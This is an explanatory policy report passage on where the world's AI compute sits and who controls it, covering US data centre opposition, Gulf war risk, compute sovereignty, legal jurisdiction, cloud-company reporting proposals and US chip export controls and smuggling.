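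Public opposition may be harder to solve through engineering. *Q1 2026* (2026), a survey by Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, lists at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter, though this may not cover the same kinds of case. Many of the delayed projects will presumably go ahead in the end, so these sums do not measure lost US capacity.

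In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide data centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order pauses new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The pause lasts up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its grid and environment, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counts fourteen states whose legislatures have considered restrictions. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. In early December a stricter New York law was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Some governments, from Alaska to Florida, now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, according to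 *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

A moratorium in one state is more likely to move a project to another state than to another country. New York is not among the leading locations for planned AI capacity. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, Texas has about a third of the US capacity planned for 2030, followed by Louisiana, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The bills to block new development in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma therefore matter more for the national share than New York's order. A federal moratorium, which some members of Congress have proposed, would matter most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the opposition as a "genuine political groundswell", but think the broadest of these efforts are unlikely to succeed.

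### The Gulf, and the risk of war

The best-known alternatives to American sites are in the Persian Gulf, where governments can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first and can override residents' objections. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists a five-gigawatt project in the UAE and three projects in Saudi Arabia with a combined 3.5 gigawatts. Large announcements in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil bring the total to almost 24 gigawatts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the 1.4-gigawatt first phase of Stargate UAE will be complete by January 2028.

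The war between the United States and Iran showed that these plans are vulnerable to armed conflict. In March 2026, Iran struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and damaged another in Bahrain. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the US military. Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive building materials. Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, and one estimate put the price of separate war cover in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million insured, nineteen times the previous price.

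The baseline ranking, which puts the UAE first, does not account for any of this, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran two more scenarios. For a short war, they assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. A UAE site would then be worth 1.7% less than a US one. For a long war, they assumed a one-year delay, a 20% rise in the same construction costs, and a 1% premium. The UAE would then fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

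Both premiums are well below the 5% that insurers were reportedly charging. If that price was for a year's cover and had lasted, even the long-war scenario would understate insurance costs in the Gulf, unless operators insured only a small part of each site. A developer might also worry about losing the compute itself, since an insurance payout is poor compensation when replacement chips are scarce.

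Even without a war, some compute will probably spread abroad. Privacy and data laws in many countries require companies to process certain information locally, and industrial robots or live translation may need a data centre nearby. Data centres in the Gulf cannot meet either need for customers in Asia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States should build with a wider coalition of democracies. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) also favours global partnerships, along with an effort to rebuild Americans' trust in AI.

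### Projections for 2030 and 2031

Despite these pressures, the United States keeps most of the world's AI capacity in published projections. Xie and colleagues estimate that its share of AI-oriented power capacity will rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, or 35.3 of 48.5 gigawatts. China comes next with 2.5 gigawatts, then the United Kingdom with 1.4.

The projected US share of 73% rests on published expansion plans, including those for a few enormous projects. The four largest campuses in the projection are all American and total 10.1 gigawatts. Without that capacity, the US share would be about 66%. China is the bigger uncertainty. The projection includes 2.5 gigawatts there. Replacing that figure with the 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects for which SemiAnalysis gives dates would lower the US share to 53%, though that is too low because not all of those projects are for AI. The Gulf has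 little capacity in the projection. The United Kingdom ranks third with 1.4 gigawatts, so the UAE can have no more than that in 2030, although it has announced five gigawatts.

Europe 2031 estimates a similar US share by a different method. It forecasts that AI data centre capacity worldwide will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031, based on how many advanced chips the industry can make. It then allocates about 15% to China, about 5% to Europe and about 11% to other countries, which leaves "a bit less than 70%" for the United States. The European figure comes from a list of known and announced sites and assumes that companies will build most of them. The Chinese figure comes from other forecasters' unpublished work. In a second scenario, Europe pursues a much more ambitious policy and triples its share to 15%, and the US share falls by around nine percentage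 points, to about 60%.

The US figure is what remains after subtracting the other figures from the total, so nobody has checked whether the country could power it. The US share is just under 70% of 370 gigawatts, or about 255 gigawatts. The US grid has roughly 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity today, and by one estimate it added the equivalent of only 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock supply between 2000 and 2023. The public plans that Xie and colleagues collected total 35 gigawatts by 2030. Growth in US power supply has picked up since 2023, but adding 255 gigawatts in five years would be extremely hard. If the chips are produced but the US can't power them all, some will go to countries that can, and the US share will be lower than forecast.

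### Would strict rules drive data centres abroad?

Opponents of strict US rules on AI often argue that developers would respond by building elsewhere. The Carnegie figures allow a rough test of this. Suppose a new federal safety review delayed every data centre by three months. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt site $543 million, so if the cost of delay is proportional to its length, the review would cost the site about $136 million, or 1.4% of its value.

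The model's own result for a three-month delay is somewhat higher, at $178 million, or 1.8%. The figures differ partly because the model discounts cash flows a year at a time, so a slightly longer delay can look cheaper than it is if it pushes the purchase of billions of dollars' worth of chips into the following year. The true figure is probably near these two. Since most costs grow with the size of the site, a one-gigawatt campus would lose roughly $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

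Those are large sums, but they would change the ranking only where countries are already close. In the short-war scenario, the UAE is 1.7% behind the United States, and the review would make the two about equal. It would also narrow the American lead over Finland, Canada and India, and might reverse it for one or two of them. A year's delay would put all three ahead of the United States. The relocation argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause in construction than against a review that takes a few months.

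Projects already under way would rarely gain by leaving. A developer halfway through a site in Texas would avoid three months of review but need about two years to get a new site powered in the UAE, and longer in most of the other countries. The threat to move is credible mainly for projects where construction has not started. Even then, the destination needs enough spare power for a very large campus, and it may have unwelcome rules, such as copyright laws that make it harder to train frontier models.

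A rule that reduces a data centre's revenue could encourage relocation more than a short delay would. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of a site. If the same ratio holds for losses, a rule that cut revenue by 1% would lower the site's value by about as much as a three-month delay. Lawmakers worried about relocation should therefore consider limits on how operators may use their chips, as well as how long permits take.

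Moving servers abroad would often not free a company from US rules. Under nationality jurisdiction, a state has legal authority over its own companies, including what they do abroad. Congress could therefore require American developers to test their models or report large training runs wherever the chips are. US tax law already applies overseas in this way. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign companies that run data centres there, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that American companies would still owe the relevant US taxes on their global profits.

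Product rules also apply regardless of where the chips are, so training a model in Abu Dhabi would not exempt it from a safety test required for sale in the United States. To escape both kinds of rule, a developer would have to stop being an American company and give up its American customers. It would probably still want Nvidia chips, and the US government controls their export.

This reply works less well for rules about the building itself. Limits on a site's water use or demand on the grid apply only where the site is, so a developer can avoid them by building elsewhere, though the regulator may find that acceptable. Inspections are a harder case because US officials can enter a data centre in Texas under US law, but would need the Emirati government's consent to enter one in the UAE, even if the operator was American and willing to let them in.

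## Who controls the compute inside a data centre?

Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in France, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents some of them to a German carmaker. The French government can send inspectors into the building or have the grid operator cut its power. The US government can give legal orders to Microsoft, because Microsoft is an American company. It also has authority over Nvidia, so it can control whether new chips arrive. The carmaker chooses what its rented chips compute from hour to hour.

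Four parties therefore have some control over the same machines: the host state, the operator's home state, the chip supplier's home state, and the company that rents the capacity. If the data centre were in Texas and OpenAI rented it, all four would be American. Many of the largest AI sites are like this, so it is easy to attribute to their location power that comes from the companies' nationality. When a data centre is abroad, these roles are split between countries.

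| Party | What it can usually do | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Enter the building, seize machines, cut off power | Run the machines or read their contents without the operator's help |
| Operator's home state | Order the company to hand over records or drop a customer | Enter the building without the host state's consent |
| Chip supplier's home state | Stop sales of new chips | Switch off chips already delivered |
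| Company renting the capacity | Choose which models to train and run | Keep working if the operator cuts it off |

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments worried about depending on foreign machines often say they want "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. The French site in the example counts as French at the level of territory and American at the other two.

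To see which countries have sovereignty at each level, the researchers took a census of public clouds, which are open to any paying customer. They chose nine providers that together hold about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They listed each provider's cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres, and recorded which regions offered AI chips.

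ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that only 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, and that these 132 were spread over 33 countries. In 24 of the countries, customers could rent chips suitable for training, while the other nine had chips suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China had 22 and the countries of the European Union had 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

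Far fewer countries count as sovereign if their own companies must also run the data centres. The researchers counted only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries". They acknowledge that small local cloud companies, which the census leaves out, may matter a good deal in their home markets. The European countries no longer qualify when sovereignty is judged by who supplies the chips, because Nvidia supplies most of the chips in the census and no European company is a major supplier.

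The census shows where customers can rent a type of chip but not how many chips are there, which OECD's *The geography of AI compute* calls the method's main limitation. The United States hosts nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute but has only 20% of the regions, about the same as the European Union. The census also leaves out clusters that companies build for themselves, such as Colossus 2. The OECD has since automated the census and now looks at smaller areas within each region, but OECD's *AI compute* says providers still do not disclose how many chips they have.

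According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. This figure appears to come from the same Oxford research. If so, it partly reflects which providers the research covered, since six of the nine were American or Chinese and the three European ones were small.

### Chips designed in America and made in Taiwan

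Almost every country depends on the United States for AI chips. Epoch AI tracks chips from five suppliers, and four of them (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) are American. The fifth is Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

The United States depends on Taiwan in turn, because TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies design. The three levels don't capture this dependence because they are based on the vendor's nationality, not the factory's location. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt American AI developers no matter how many data centres the United States had. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, so a blockade would probably hurt Chinese developers more.

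A chip supplier's home state can mainly limit how fast other countries add compute. If the United States stopped all chip sales to a country, the chips already there would keep running, perhaps for years. However, Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that received no new chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share of the world total. This is a serious threat to a government that wants to keep up with the frontier, but much less so to one that only needs to keep existing services running, such as hospital software.

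The threat also gives the target a reason to find another supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia, on paper, as China's leading source of new AI computing power, after tighter US controls interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

Under the territorial principle, one of several grounds for state authority in international law, a state may regulate conduct on its soil, or conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The US Treasury relied on territory in the 2000s when it subpoenaed payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The subpoenas went to SWIFT's operations centre in the United States, where the computers holding the records were located.

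Under the nationality principle, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. The best-known example in computing is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American investigators with a warrant or similar legal order make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. China has also passed laws that require its companies to meet government requests for data held abroad, according to Richardson and colleagues.

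In June 2025, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee that data was safe from US investigators, even when the data was stored in France under a service it marketed as sovereign, according to the newsletter essay *Sovereign Compute*. European customers had often assumed that data in Paris or Frankfurt was safe. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says that sovereign services "often reconfigure" a customer's dependence.

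The CLOUD Act covers only data, though, and an AI regulator would want more than that. The Act does not let an official order Microsoft to halt a training run in Paris, count the chips there or refuse a customer. The nationality principle would allow Congress to pass a law granting such powers, but the principle alone does not oblige companies to do anything. Claims that the United States already "controls" American-run data centres abroad often overlook the need for such a law.

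### From a legal claim to control

Even with a suitable law, a state controls the compute only if someone complies with its orders. If a US court ordered Microsoft to shut down a customer's training run in Paris and a French court forbade it to do so, Microsoft would have to disobey one of them. The US court could fine the parent company and hold its executives in contempt, while the French court could fine the subsidiary and French police could guard the server hall. Microsoft's choice would depend on which penalty it feared more and on whether its engineers could shut down the run from the United States.

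In most such conflicts the home state probably has more leverage, because the company's leadership and most of its assets are there. That leverage is limited, though, because French customers would have good reason to leave American clouds if Washington often overrode French law. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would need to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it did over the CLOUD Act.

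*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them within local limits and policies. By this definition, a government with legal jurisdiction over a data centre but no access to its operations has very little sovereignty over it.

Requiring operational control seems too strict for most regulation. A tax office does not run the businesses it taxes, and it collects most of what they owe because they expect to be caught if they don't pay. A regulator that wants developers to test their models can work the same way. Operational control matters more in an emergency, for instance if officials had to stop a dangerous model within hours and the only people who could do it worked for a company in another country.

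### American operators outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues made the only broad attempt to measure how much foreign compute the United States could reach through its companies. They listed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and recorded who ran each one.

Researchers compiled a list of "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, by searching for them in 193 countries between April and September 2024. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each country had any such projects, and searched Google and industry databases where it returned nothing clear. They took no information directly from Perplexity's summaries, and reviewed every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The final list covers 123 countries and $360 billion of existing and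 planned investment.

The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
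| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these tended to be large and made up almost half of the total value. When the researchers also counted owners, funders and hardware suppliers, American companies had a part in projects worth 68% of all investment and 93% of investment in AI projects. In every AI project where the researchers could identify the type of GPU, it was an American design.

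American and Chinese operators mostly worked in different countries. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, had Chinese operators but no American ones. Five countries had both: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins argue in *Weaponized interdependence in a bipolar world* that two rival networks give third countries freedom they would not have with one. The 775 projects suggest that few countries have used that freedom to host both, though a government can also bargain by threatening to switch.

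The 48% depends on treating investment as a stand-in for compute, because few projects publish their number of chips. This is reasonable for new AI data centres, where most of the money goes on computing equipment, but less so across the whole list. A billion dollars spent on ordinary servers in 2020 bought far less AI compute than a billion spent on GPUs in 2024, and sometimes none. Building costs and bulk discounts vary too. Companies also announce sums they plan to spend over many years and may never spend.

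Over a third of the investment has no identified operator, perhaps often because the project was still being planned. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of the value, so their true share of all the investment could be well above 48%. The search may also have understated the American share, because a question about "sovereign" projects could miss an ordinary Amazon site that nobody describes that way. It could instead have overstated that share, because American companies publicise their investments widely, while a state laboratory may reveal neither its budget nor its existence.

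"Operator" is also a broad term. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own computers. Jurisdiction over Equinix may allow the US government to have a data centre shut, but not to find out what the computers inside are doing.

### How far does US legal reach extend?

Combining this study with the customs-based estimate of where AI compute is located gives a rough figure for American legal reach. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. If American companies run 48% of that 18%, they run a further 8.6% of the world total:

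72% + (48% × 18%) ≈ 81%

About 9% of the world's AI compute is outside both US reach and China. That would be about 1.5 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents estimated for the end of 2025. This is nearly as much as OpenAI was using at the time, but it is divided among many owners in many countries, and most of the chips are American designs.

Richardson and colleagues made a similar calculation and got 76% for all compute and up to 80% for AI. For the US hosting share, they used Synergy's figure of 54%, which covers only the biggest cloud and internet companies. They also applied the American operators' share to everything outside the United States, including China, where American operators probably run very little. Starting from AI compute and excluding China avoids both problems.

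The 81% is still rough because it multiplies a share of chips delivered between 2022 and 2026 by a share of money announced up to September 2024, before many of the largest foreign AI projects. The sample behind the 48% also includes some projects in China, but excluding Chinese operators' domestic projects would raise the American share only to 50%. Unidentified operators make a bigger difference, as the table shows.

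| American operators' share of AI compute outside the US and China | US legal reach | Outside both US reach and China |
|---|---|---|
| One-third, if the sample overstates their role | 78% | 12% |
| 48%, their share of all investment in the sample | 81% | 9% |
| 56%, their share of AI investment | 82% | 8% |
| 84%, if they also run every project with no identified operator | 87% | 3% |

The operators' share affects only the 18% that is in neither country, so even a large error in that share changes the estimate of US reach by only a few percentage points. If the location figures are right, US reach must be between 72% and 90%.

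Chip ownership data provide a partial check. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites held about 3%, and Epoch AI says the cloud company CoreWeave probably had somewhat more. These seven American companies alone owned about 77%, including any chips they held abroad. The United States also has jurisdiction over foreign-owned chips on its soil, so a total near 81% is plausible. However, the location and ownership data both come from Epoch AI and may share some errors.

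The US government has stronger control over the 72% on American soil than over the other nine percentage points of the 81%. It can send its own officials into data centres in the United States, but abroad it has to act through a company, under a law that may not yet exist, and the host country may object.

### Owners and users of the chips

National figures understate how concentrated ownership is among companies. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to some 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Almost four-fifths of that is its own TPUs, so Google supplies the chips for most of the compute it runs. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total.

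Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between that 5% and the customs-based estimate that 10% of AI compute is in China. The 5% ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. Neither the 5% nor the 10% includes the capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which may run on an American supplier's chips.

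Governments own little of the compute. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that foreign governments support to serve their national interests. Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects. It uses "ownership" loosely, to mean which company controls the chips. Outside investors may own part of a site or hold its chips as security for a loan.

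Epoch AI has separately estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
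| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the world total. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which adverts to show. DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

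Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute, so they depend on companies that are also their competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, DeepMind, builds rival models. A regulator could use that dependence by asking cloud companies to record what their customers do or to enforce rules on them. Richardson and colleagues focus largely on this regulatory role when they discuss American operators abroad.

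All five developers are American, so a US law addressed to them would apply whichever data centre they used, even one run by a foreign company. For rules on frontier models, this may matter more than the 81% figure.

Sometimes a developer does not control even the chips that run its own model. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), when a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI gets a share of some of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Counting this capacity might raise OpenAI's compute total by around 25%. A rule that made developers responsible for all use of their models would therefore work only with the cloud companies' help.

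Most organisations that rent computing power are much smaller than these developers, and those outside the United States usually rent it from an American company. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. A bank in Nairobi or a ministry in Lima may therefore have to consider whether American investigators could seek its data, even if it has never signed a contract in the United States.

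### Who makes the daily decisions

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis site that its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built to train Grok. The site has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. The contract between the two companies changed what the machines were used for, while their location, operator, Nvidia chips and the government they were under stayed the same.

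Private companies make nearly all decisions about how the compute inside a data centre is used. They choose which customers get scarce chips and at what price, how much capacity goes to training, and when a model is ready for public use. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in the journal *International Organization*, calls this "infrastructural power", a private authority that comes from controlling AI's technical foundations, and describes it as outside state control.

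Day to day, companies decide how the compute inside a data centre is used, although a government can overrule a company that is on its territory or has its nationality, and can punish it for refusing. The US government has jurisdiction over Colossus 1 on every ground described here, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI decided which company's models would run there.

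## What can the US government do with this position?

So far the US government has used its position in AI mainly to limit foreign access to chips and models. It has stopped many advanced chips from going to China, made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips elsewhere, and for several weeks in 2026 restricted access to two American models. It has done much less to regulate how American developers build and test their systems, although the five best-resourced developers are all under its jurisdiction.

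| Lever | What the power rests on | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on cloud companies | Data centres on US soil, and American operators | Begun under President Biden, whose order President Trump revoked |
| Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers | American chip technology | In force since November 2026 |
| Export controls on chips | American chip technology | In force since 2022, with many changes |
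| Limits on access to models | American developers | Several weeks in mid-2026 |
| Safety rules for developers | American developers | No comprehensive federal law |

Only the legal duties on cloud companies depend much on hosting data centres. The other powers come from the nationality of chip designers and AI developers, and the United States would keep those powers even if half its data centres moved to Canada.

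### Rules for cloud companies

A government that wants to know who is training a large model can ask the company that rents out the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies protect models and data from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check customers' identities and some of their claims, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar under anti-money-laundering laws, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse boarding to some people.

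Much of the necessary information is on the customer's bill. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for five months and runs them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed performs about 10²⁶ operations, which was the reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. The cloud company can work out the number of operations from the number of chips and hours, without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues think the company could probably also distinguish training from inference, using technical data it already collects.

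A cloud company could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, may eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. Until then, the cloud company could tell a regulator that a very large training run had taken place and who was behind it, and the regulator would have to ask the developer about the rest.

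Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. These duties relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so extending them to American customers, as Heim and colleagues wanted, would have needed a different legal basis. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

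Another difficulty is that many developers supply their own computing. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own most of the chips they use, and together they accounted for just over half of the compute that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover in-house computing too, so that developers can't avoid them by calling the work internal. But Google would then be keeping records on itself, and it has more reason to hide what its own laboratory does than Microsoft has to hide what OpenAI does with rented chips. The scheme would therefore work best for developers that rent.

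Customers could also split a job between several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest amount of computing. A regulator would have to combine the companies' records to detect this. Heim and colleagues also warn that customers may move to countries with looser rules if only one country acts, and that foreign governments may avoid American providers that report to the US government.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

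For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) described this as generally permitted if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a forbidden use. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed this when it took effect on November 19, 2026.

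The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The bureau decides applications case by case.

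"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is roughly 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

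The threshold is low, at less than 1% of the cluster that trained Grok 4. At the efficiency assumed above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The bureau presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it also covers companies that only run a model for a fairly large number of users.

The rule includes several measures against evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over connected buildings. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.

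Commerce has no general power over cloud contracts, so the rule relies on controlling chip exports. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department also cited the act to skip the usual public comments before a rule takes effect, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia keeps an unlicensed Chinese customer, American officials cannot switch off its machines, but they can stop it from getting more. An operator therefore has a strong reason to comply if it wants next year's chips, and less reason if it is content with those it has.

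The rule may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, and a chip installed in Ohio has not left the country. The bureau's stated concern is also computing power in foreign data centres. If Chinese customers can still rent chips in the United States, the government has restricted their use of foreign data centres more tightly than their use of American ones, where its legal authority is greatest. Biden's customer identification scheme was meant to address such cases.

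Enforcement will also depend on what operators know about their customers. The rule requires foreign data centres to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which covers some of the identity checks that Heim and colleagues proposed, but a customer can hide behind a front company. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next. The chips that run these systems can be used to train a language model later the same day, so someone has to check how they are being used.

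### Export controls since 2022

The controls on chip sales are older and have changed repeatedly. They apply to chips made in Taiwan as well as those shipped from the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US authority to foreign goods made with certain American technology or software. The US government can therefore block a sale from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in Shenzhen even if the chip never enters the United States.

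| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, and licences for Chinese-owned companies outside China |
| January 2025 | Diffusion framework requires licences for advanced chips worldwide |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, lifted in July |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the diffusion framework |
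| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| May 2026 | Commerce tells exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule, licences for five more countries, formal end of the diffusion framework |

The January 2025 framework, issued in the Biden administration's final days, was the most ambitious. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that it required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country. There were exceptions for destinations that raised no security concerns. The framework also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Enforcing it would have given Washington a say in most large AI data centres outside the United States.

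Technology companies and US allies objected to the diffusion framework, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. The announcement caused confusion about older rules. Since 2023, Chinese-owned companies had needed a licence for advanced chips even in countries where other buyers did not. The framework had restated that requirement, so some exporters may have concluded that it had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance saying that the requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the guidance as clarifying a requirement that had remained in force throughout.

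By then the uncertainty had lasted a year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. The guidance left those sales in place and let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026). In November the bureau went further and took a position on the legality of some past arrangements with Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster call "contestable".

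The US government has loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China over the same period. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that default with case-by-case review in January 2026. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

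The US government can use export controls to set conditions on chip sales as well as to block them. A licence can require a foreign buyer to secure its data centre or report on its customers, and in principle it could require safety tests of the models trained there. The government would then be regulating foreign data centres through a power it already has. However, it has mostly chosen conditions that keep compute from China, and a buyer with another source of chips could refuse the conditions.

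The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States that file monthly reports. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. If licences prove slow, the exemption will increase the share of foreign compute that American companies run, and so the amount that the US government can reach through them.

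The United States may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on governments that tolerate evasion. These threats are more credible against Malaysia than against a country that sells little to the United States and buys few American chips.

### How many chips get through

The estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute is based on Epoch AI's median figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

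The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First they looked at how chips leave the legal market. They listed the cases in indictments and news investigations, which involved almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. They reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming in their central case that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This method gave a median of 530,000.

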